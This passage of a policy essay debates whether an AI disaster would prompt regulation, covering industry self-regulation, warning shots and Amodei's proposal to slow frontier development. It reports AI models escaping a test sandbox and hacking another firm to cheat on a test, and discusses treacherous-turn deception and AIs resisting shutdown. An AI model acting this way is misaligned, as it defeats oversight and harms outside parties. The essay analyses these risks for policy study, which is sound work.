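The strongest part of the case is that a backlash does harm that people easily overlook. Where countries burned coal instead of building reactors, the smoke killed people whom nobody counted as victims of a nuclear accident. If a backlash against AI delayed a cure by ten years, the patients who died waiting would be just as easy to overlook.

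The second and fourth steps are weaker. The article assumes that the new rules would go too far, but a disaster would be evidence of how dangerous AI is. If it showed that developers could not control their own agents, strict rules might be the right response even if they slowed progress. The fourth step holds only if Chinese developers continue at full speed after a disaster that has frightened everyone else.

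### What people in the industry expect

Wooldridge thinks AI could collapse as airships did after the Hindenburg fire. He made the comparison in February 2026, shortly before a Royal Society lecture called "This is not the AI we were promised", and blamed commercial pressure for the risk. Sample (2026) writes in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* that companies are so desperate to win customers that they release products before anyone fully understands what these can do or how they might fail. As evidence, Wooldridge cited the number of chatbots whose safeguards users can easily bypass. He called the pressure "unbearable" and a Hindenburg moment "very plausible" in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026).

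The history of airships supports him only in part. The British airship R101 crashed in France in 1930 and killed 48 people, more than the 36 who died in the Hindenburg disaster of 1937. Britain stopped building airships after the R101 crash, but Germany kept carrying passengers in them for almost seven more years. Travellers lost little when they abandoned airships after the Hindenburg, because aeroplanes were about to offer the same journeys much faster. An airline began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Nothing comparable is ready to replace AI, so its users would find it harder to give up.

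According to Tangermann's summary of a March 2026 report in The Economist, the heads of AI companies worried that a catastrophe would make the public reject their technology. Tangermann connected this worry with the war in Iran, where the Pentagon had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to select targets. An American strike on an Iranian elementary school had killed more than 160 people, and the military refused to say whether AI had helped to plan it. A case like that could turn people against AI even if no one established what the AI did. The government was not urging caution, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to "accelerate like hell".

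By October, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt, according to Curi (2026) in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

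The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. But they thought a shutdown would be difficult because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy relies heavily on data centre construction, and anyone can already download capable open models. So the people who fear a backlash most are unsure that it could stop AI. Much of their preparation is political, with company executives briefing members of Congress to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. These briefings might soften the backlash, but they would not help prevent the disaster.

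### The proposed remedies and what became of them

An article in Just Security recommended that the government prepare by testing models itself, collecting reports of incidents, and agreeing with companies in advance on who would do what in a crisis. It presented all three measures as oversight that would not burden companies with red tape.

The AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was responsible for testing. It had recruited specialists from companies and universities and was developing evaluations of advanced models with the company Scale AI. The article also recommended that national security agencies work with developers to find out whether models could help foreign adversaries carry out cyber, biological, nuclear or radiological attacks. Officials who had tested the models would see dangers earlier. After an accident, they could judge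 whether one company had made a mistake or every similar model had the same fault.

The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security and American competitiveness. It has continued to test models, including Chinese ones. The article had also warned of a reported plan to dismiss 500 NIST employees. The agency dismissed far fewer at first, but hundreds more left during 2025, many by accepting offers to resign or retire early.

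In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secret tests can still find dangerous models, but they do much less to preserve public trust, which was the purpose of the 2025 proposals.

The article compared its proposed incident reporting system to the way the government tracks cybersecurity breaches. If several companies reported the same kind of failure, officials could write a rule for that failure and leave the rest of the technology alone. With a system like this, the operators at Chernobyl might have learned what had caused the Leningrad accident. The federal government has no general system of this kind for AI, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents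 to the state, normally within 15 days.

For joint response plans, the article proposed building on an AI safety board at the Department of Homeland Security that brought together company heads and officials. It was probably too late for that, because the department had ended all memberships of its advisory committees in January 2025, about seven weeks before the article appeared. The administration took up part of the idea that July, when it told agencies in its AI Action Plan to include AI in their plans for responding to cyber incidents.

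### Why a company may leave safety to others

The backlash argument gives the AI industry as a whole a good reason to prevent accidents, but it gives each company a much weaker one. Suppose that six companies build frontier models, and that a disaster caused by any of them would cost every company $100 billion in lost business. Each can spend $5 billion on a safety measure that lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

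| What happens | Cost to one company | Expected saving for that company | Expected saving for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pays | $5 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| All six pay | $5 billion | $12 billion | $72 billion |

A company that considers only its own profits will not pay, although all six would be better off if everyone did. Even if all six agreed to pay, any of them could gain by quietly dropping out, because it would save $5 billion and lose only $2 billion. Economists call this free-riding. Competition makes dropping out more tempting, since a company that stops to test its product may lose customers to one that does not. CNAS (2025) similarly concludes that real companies lack the commercial incentives to manage these risks in the national interest.

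The example leaves out the extra damage to the company that caused the disaster, such as lawsuits and lost customers. If that company stood to lose $300 billion instead of $100 billion, the measure would save it an expected $6 billion and be worth buying. So a company has less incentive to prevent a disaster if the public would blame AI in general rather than that company alone. People who fear a Chernobyl moment expect the public to blame AI in general. Chernobyl did damage companies that had nothing to do with it. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, although none used the Soviet design. To the extent that the backlash argument is accurate, safety can't be left to individual companies.

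### Hiding incidents

A company that fears a backlash can try to prevent accidents or hide them, and hiding them is often easier, at least at first. The reputation that AI companies share may even encourage concealment, because a rival that learns of an incident also has reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI provided evidence on the other side in July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. But the victim might have revealed the intrusion even if OpenAI hadn't. An escape that harmed nobody outside the company would be easier to hide, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there have been. CNAS's 2025 report had predicted that voluntary arrangements for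 sharing information with the government would become inadequate as companies had more to lose from openness.

American aviation encourages pilots to report their own mistakes by protecting those who do. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. A similar arrangement could reveal many AI near misses. It would be less suitable for serious incidents, because victims and the public would reasonably want to know which company was responsible.

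### Whether companies can police one another

Shared reputation also gives each company a reason to care how its rivals behave. In the example above, a company that drops out saves $5 billion but costs the other five a combined $10 billion, so they could afford to pay inspectors to catch it, or to punish it for leaving.

Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar, applies this reasoning to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in October 2026. He argues that the largest firms are "hostages of one another". If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission. He thinks government regulation remains essential, but he wants companies to act before an accident destroys their credibility and leads to court cases against them. He believes it is only a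 matter of time before an incident shuts down a power grid or a water system, or causes mass misdiagnosis in hospitals.

His model is the American nuclear industry, whose companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the result in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says that INPO's oversight goes "well beyond" that of the federal regulator. But Futurism reported that several new reactor companies have avoided requests to join. These companies can benefit from the industry's good reputation without being inspected by INPO.

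The chemical industry had less success. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared for their shared reputation and adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in a study published in 2000 and found no sign that joining made a company reduce its pollution faster. They blamed the lack of penalties for breaking the code.

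On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted voluntary commitments at the White House, promising independent audits and strong internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the document has little legal force. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed this form of self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left important questions open. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, had less faith in self-regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he calls for a way to ensure that AI companies act in the public interest.

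A stronger version may follow. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

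FINRA has powers that Responsible Care lacked. It can fine or expel brokers, federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with similar powers could deal with free-riders, but if companies could leave at will, it would probably lose the ones that most needed inspecting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* likewise argued in July that the success of such a body would depend on the details of its design.

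Even a strong American standards body would have no authority over developers abroad. Curi describes a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. The theft could still have happened even if Anthropic had followed every rule set by an American body.

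## The view that only a disaster will make governments act

A law applies even to companies that stay out of standards bodies. Some people who want a strong law on AI think governments will not pass one until AI causes a disaster. A few describe a Chernobyl moment as the best outcome still available, because they expect the alternative to be a catastrophe that nobody survives. Much of this discussion goes back to a private remark by the head of a leading AI company. Stuart Russell has repeated the remark in public without naming the speaker.

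### Russell's story

Russell has told the story at least three times. He told it in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a episode of the podcast The Diary of a CEO dated 4 December 2025, which Spoken Goods summarises in *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*. He told it to Whitworth the same month, and again at an AI summit in India in February 2026, as NDTV reported in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

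| Telling | What the executive thought |
|---|---|
| The Diary Of A CEO, December 2025 | There are two possible outcomes: a disaster like Chernobyl that forces governments to regulate, or a much worse loss of control |
| Whitworth, December 2025 | Only a government can stop the arms race, and none will without a "Chernobyl-scale disaster"; something like this is "the best we can hope for" |
| NDTV, February 2026 | The outlook is so bleak that a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" is the best case, because governments would then regulate |

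The wording changes, but the substance is nearly the same. The claim that governments won't act without a disaster is a forecast, while "the best we can hope for" sounds more like a wish, although people also say it of things they dread. The executive seems to have dreaded a disaster, since Russell told Whitworth that the executive was worried about such an event. That would also fit The Economist's report that heads of AI companies feared one.

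Everything public about the remark comes from Russell, who hasn't named the executive, so others can't ask the executive what he meant or whether he still believes it. Russell campaigns for regulation, and the story helps his case. His consistency is some reason to trust him, but he may still have misunderstood the remark.

Some news reports have broadened Russell's story about a single executive. NDTV's report opens by attributing to Russell himself the view that only such a disaster could jolt world leaders into acting, although in the same appearance he asked governments to act early. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* changes the one executive to "some executives". Russell does claim more broadly that nearly all the leading chief executives privately admit an enormous risk and that some say they wish they could stop. But according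 to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he added "I believe" when he said that each of them "wants to disarm".

### Why nothing less might work

The executive's reasoning, which does not depend on who he is, begins with a danger that heads of AI companies have acknowledged in public. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

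Russell told the news agency AFP that if a company tried to stop alone, rivals would quickly overtake it and its investors would dismiss the chief executive. The danger would hardly shrink, because the other companies would carry on. A law could restrain every company in a country at once, so an executive might welcome a rule that he would never adopt on his own.

This explains why an executive keeps building AI, but not why he doesn't openly ask for the law. In October 2025 Russell and about 800 others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until developers could do it safely, and neither Altman nor Amodei signed. Russell told Whitworth that investors would not tolerate anyone with "second thoughts". That excuse looks weaker a year later. Kennedy describes investors rushing to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 despite Amodei's warnings, and links to a Channel 4 report that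 Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow AI down. Investors evidently tolerate warnings, though they might still punish a company that slowed down.

The last step in the argument is that governments do not act on forecasts like the one Russell gave Whitworth. He said that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes today's AI 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century would give that ratio. But an official can reject the 10% as a guess, and American officials have been dismissive. Vice President JD Vance called concern about AI safety "hand-wringing", according to Tangermann.

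Politicians also have a reason to wait for a disaster, because regulation immediately imposes costs on companies that can complain, while the people it saves never learn that it saved them. After a disaster, the victims are known and voters want to hear what the government will do, which is why political scientists study such shocks as "focusing events".

Still, governments have sometimes regulated AI without a disaster. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed its reporting law in 2025. Russell says that China makes companies submit AI systems to rigorous government testing, and he describes the United States as "to some extent" the odd one out. The executive may have meant, more narrowly, that only a disaster would produce rules strong enough to end the race. That is more plausible, because a company can comply with most testing and reporting rules and still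 develop AI as fast as it can.

### What Hinton and Christiano expect from a warning

Hinton is more hopeful about what a disaster could achieve. According to Landymore, Hinton expects "world leaders other than Trump" to "sit up and take notice" after a brownout.

That is a large exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. Other governments could keep these companies' products out of their markets, and the Netherlands could restrict sales by the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But restraining American developers against the wishes of an American president would be much harder.

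Hinton thinks a disaster may persuade governments where argument has failed, but he isn't waiting for one, either. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). The next month he told Kennedy that people could still do a lot to prevent AI from exterminating humanity, and he doubted that the risk of China getting there first was a good reason to press on.

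Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses an economic model of the AI race to dispute the idea that a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", would bring about global cooperation and make developers put safety ahead of speed. Tan attributes this idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but the post Tan cites, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), does not contain that prediction.

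Christiano imagined a world that relies on AI systems, some of which seek influence and behave well only as long as it helps them. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People would understand the problem in general but not know how big it was, and fixing it might be expensive. So they might not be able to respond until they had "a clear warning shot".

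On this view, a response may require a warning shot, but a warning shot would not guarantee a response or cooperation between countries. Elsewhere in the post, Christiano imagines some states holding back AI and rapidly falling behind the rest, economically and militarily. He also points out that people who are good at catching small failures may never get a medium-sized warning.

He was more optimistic about researchers. *Why AI risk might be solved*, a newsletter summary of four conversations, lists him among those who expected the machine learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. Laboratory experiments could provide that evidence without hurting anyone.

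### Hoping for a disaster

Someone who predicts that only a disaster will make governments act does not necessarily want one. A doctor can expect a patient to quit smoking only after a heart attack and still hope the patient never has one. But the prediction can do harm if people who believe it stop pressing for laws that might have passed.

One moral objection to hoping for a disaster is that it treats people's deaths as a way to persuade politicians. Russell's examples could involve thousands or millions of deaths, and the victims would have no say in the matter. This hope would be worse coming from the head of an AI company, who may be one of the few people able to prevent the disaster.

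Russell told Whitworth that, in the executive's view, such an event would not be "pleasant" but was the only way to get regulation, and that without regulation a much bigger disaster would follow. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which is 80 times the toll of a disaster that killed a million people.

The sum is correct, but it relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that only a disaster can lead to regulation. In the podcast version of the story, the executive considers just two outcomes, a loss of control or a disaster followed by regulation, and leaves out regulation before any disaster. The second is that governments would respond with rules that made extinction less likely. They might instead regulate the wrong thing, or decide that their own country had to build powerful AI before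 anyone else did.

The same reasoning would also justify letting an accident happen, or even causing one, and few people would accept that. Someone who holds the executive's view can answer that he is only ranking outcomes, and that a smaller disaster is better than extinction. That answer works as long as the ranking doesn't affect what he does. Christiano's point about small failures shows how it could. Every fault that a company catches early is a warning the public never receives, so an executive who was counting on a disaster to make governments act would have a reason to regret his safety team's success.

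### Preparing before one happens

People can prepare for a disaster without hoping for one, or even believing that only a disaster will lead to regulation. The most detailed plan of work is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher belong to a policy team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of current AI development. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They would prefer governments to use it before any disaster, and warn that an emergency can lead to a halt only if humanity survives it.

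Their agenda contains about 400 research questions. Those on warning shots include:

- Which events would serve as warnings, and to whom? Candidates include a small disaster, an AI that slowly acquires resources on its own, and one that tries to do something its developers did not intend and fails. Evidence that convinces some people leaves others unmoved, so researchers need to know what would persuade the officials who decide.
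- What should a company do if it catches its AI scheming, and how should the government respond?
- Can researchers stage a convincing demonstration that puts nobody at risk?
- How would anyone shut down a capable AI that had copied itself onto outside computers? Past responses to computer worms may help, as may rules that make computing companies check who their customers are.
- How can governments make sure that the lasting response deals with the whole danger and does not stop at "shallow, local patches"?

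A staged AI failure might avoid the moral objection by alarming officials without killing anyone. But it might alarm them less than a real disaster, such as a week-long banking outage, because a company can more easily dismiss a laboratory result as artificial.

Barnett and Scher also ask whether an American president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, and under what powers. They ask which parts of an Off Switch would take a long time to build and which could wait until shortly before use. Lawyers and engineers could start on these questions now, and the answers would be useful even if no disaster came.

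Preparation matters because frightened legislators tend to adopt proposals that already exist. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Many members had little time to read it. A good AI bill prepared in advance could pass as quickly after a disaster, but so could a bad one. AI companies are already briefing members of Congress on what should follow a disaster.

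Few people seem to be doing this work in public. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "almost no one" is planning what to do when a warning comes, and that ambiguous events are especially neglected. The outages of November 2026 show why such events are difficult. Officials and critics could not agree on whether AI was involved, so even if a bill had been ready, there would have been no obvious time to introduce it.

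*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is unclear whether warnings will come and that the world is not ready to make full use of them. A near escape might teach a careful international project to be more careful, but the supplement compares today's developers to alchemists who see their colleagues going mad from a poison that none of them can identify. If the supplement is right, drafting legislation in advance is not enough, because someone also has to understand AI well enough to learn the right lesson from the accident.

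A legislature could settle part of this beforehand by passing a law that took effect only if investigators found, for example, that an AI agent had broken into outside systems and resisted attempts to stop it. Officials would then have a definite question to answer after an ambiguous event. Legislators might also find it easier to vote for limits that would not bind anyone until then. But they would have to pass the law before the disaster, and the executive in Russell's story says governments will not act until one happens.

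## The view that AI should slow down before any disaster

Waiting for a disaster makes sense only if people would survive it, understand it and still be able to act on it. Many people who want AI developers to slow down before any disaster doubt that all three would be true. For years most of them worked outside the big AI companies. Then, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies said they agreed. They have not settled how much to slow down, who should check that companies do so, or what to do about China.

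### Why the first disaster might come too late

People might not be able to recover from the first large AI failure. If a misaligned AI system worked out that its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they knew its real aims, it would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such a system would pass its safety tests, and the public would get no warning before the disaster.

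*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this worry has become less convincing because AI systems have turned out to have very uneven abilities and may not improve in one sudden leap. A system with uneven abilities may well try something harmful before it can succeed. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 seem to be an example, since they did little damage. But people mostly learn about the systems that fail, so this case is weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave.

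Even a clear warning might leave too little time to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The European Union took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He wrote that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now produced most of the leading developers' code.

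By the time of a disaster, people might also depend on AI too much to restrain it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. If one AI model checked prescriptions, approved payments and maintained the software that hospitals and banks run on, a government that switched it off after an accident would cause a second emergency. Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to slow down very early, when nobody knows what needs fixing.

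### Whether people would recognise a warning

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument that they would not. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wanted to look foolish, so everyone tried to look calm, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm lets people react without fearing embarrassment.

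Yudkowsky thought experts would always be able to explain away signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in most fields, was close. He noted that two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told his brother it was fifty years off. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers whose answers depended heavily on the wording. They expected an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when they were asked about every occupation, the estimate was 121 years.

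Accidents are open to the same kind of dispute. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the writer Gwern Branwen thought the reaction showed why warnings would fail. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Branwen's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible has happened, some people will see a warning where others see a minor bug. The post adds that several earlier warnings came to nothing because "even the experts didn't agree what was happening". It describes recognizing fluent chatbots as a warning only after years of thinking about what such an advance would mean, which most people have not done.

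Katja Grace, who led the survey that Yudkowsky cited, disagreed with him and argued that people can come to take a danger seriously without any single alarm (Grace, 2021). Nobody can point to the moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons. Expert surveys, evidence and respected people who speak up each persuade some of the public, and campaigners could deliberately produce more of these signals.

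So far, events have supported Grace's view. Yudkowsky expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction almost until AGI arrived, but by September 2026 several were asking for a slower pace. He was right that the argument would continue. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

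### Whether governments would act on one

Governments can recognise a danger and still do little about it. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used Covid-19 as a test case. Early in 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers, to press governments for better protection against pandemics as practice for AI. An obvious measure was to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few researchers wanted to do this work, and governments paid for much of it. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments still had not banned the research. If they could not stop research with so few defenders, Soares argued, they would hardly stop AI, which has enormous commercial support and poses dangers that are harder to explain.

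Yudkowsky had made the same point in general terms. His "law of continued failure" holds that a country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password for every bank account will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. If it were able to learn the right lesson from the theft, it would already have chosen better passwords.

Readers of Soares's post replied with examples of governments responding well. Governments repaired old software before the year 2000, and the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. It also tracks asteroids, although none has caused a disaster in modern times. One reader thought governments were more likely to act when the harm was sudden, when officials felt personally at risk and when a remedy already existed. An AI attack on the power grid would probably meet the first two conditions. Another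 reader defended Soares, saying that AI is a harder problem than any of these and would require governments to perform better than they ever have.

In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. Such a delay might be acceptable for virology, but AI could change beyond recognition in five years.

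Another of Soares's readers suggested that companies might respond faster than governments. A different reader had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, which put the chance at only 7%. The OpenAI breach of July 2026 may already have been such an event. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training its models. OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, compared AI improving AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Some of the signatories had probably been worried for years, but the breach gave them an occasion to say so together.

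### Licences before release

In June 2026, Stuart Russell argued in The Guardian that governments should decide whether a powerful AI system is safe before licensing a company to release it. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas after an accident it usually falls on the victims.

How much a licence would slow AI depends on the standard of proof it requires. Nobody could show that a frontier model meets the tiny limit on extinction risk that Russell has suggested, because even its developers do not fully understand it. A regulator who insisted on that limit would have to refuse every frontier model. Russell might accept that, as he has already called for a ban on superintelligence.

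A regulator could instead test for particular kinds of behaviour. Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the law should require an off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Engineers can test for both behaviours, although a model might behave differently outside the laboratory. The regulator would also need enough independence to refuse a licence to a powerful company, which the Soviet nuclear regulator lacked.

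A licence required only at release would not have covered the July breach, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test inside the company. To prevent an accident like that, somebody would have to supervise models while they are being developed.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's plan of 12 September begins with that kind of supervision. His first reason for writing it was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the July breach had convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe. He thought every frontier company should act as if the breach had been its own.

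He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same sort of continuing access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
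2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warned that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

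He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Progress would still seem fast, he wrote, but safety work would have time to keep up. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

Amodei opposed this idea when campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, and he still thinks they were wrong at the time, because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent. Studying them for such dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he thinks extra time is now worth having. His critics could reply that a pause would also have given governments three years to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which required a dangerous model.

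The larger change is from his position in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He allowed for slowing down slightly if controls on chip exports held those countries back for a few years. By September he wanted limits on the speed of progress, and he was willing to commit his own company to the first step without waiting for rivals. His view of authoritarian countries had changed much less.

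On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development.

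### What the other company heads agreed to

Altman replied on the day of the September essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, which matches Amodei's first step (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He did not say in the reply how fast OpenAI would develop new models or who would decide. In July, Altman had already said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new capabilities.

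Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace should be slower. Their agreement matters politically because officials can no longer assume that the industry opposes any limit on speed. It is much weaker as a commitment, since Musk could have meant the whole plan or only the general idea.

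A slowdown on these terms would depend on the companies trusting each other, and some of their own employees did not trust them. A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

### Who should set the pace

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished and to ask for nothing in return. He opposed government approval of models and wanted product liability to discipline developers instead. Victims could sue a company whose AI harmed them, and companies that expected to pay damages would take care. The advantages of this approach are that courts judge harm that has already occurred and no regulator has to guess which models are dangerous.

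But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company might accept a small risk of a disaster whose damages far exceed its assets, because it could lose no more than those assets. Victims must also show whose AI caused the harm, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and argues that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

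Sacks's advice also doesn't help a company that slows down while its rivals carry on. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by a single company would "change who the front-runner is" without giving society a chance to deliberate. Downes doubts that Amodei's measures fit the danger he describes. For example, an evaluator inside a company might notice that the company's agents were attacking other systems, but this would help only if somebody could stop them in time.

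Other critics distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, and spoke of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A common speed limit might protect a leader from the companies behind it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch, which would be another commercial reason to slow down.

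These motives would be a good reason to reject a plan that left the decisions to Anthropic. They are a weaker objection to outside evaluators and laws, which would bind Anthropic too. The details of those rules still matter, because a large company can afford inspections that a new competitor cannot.

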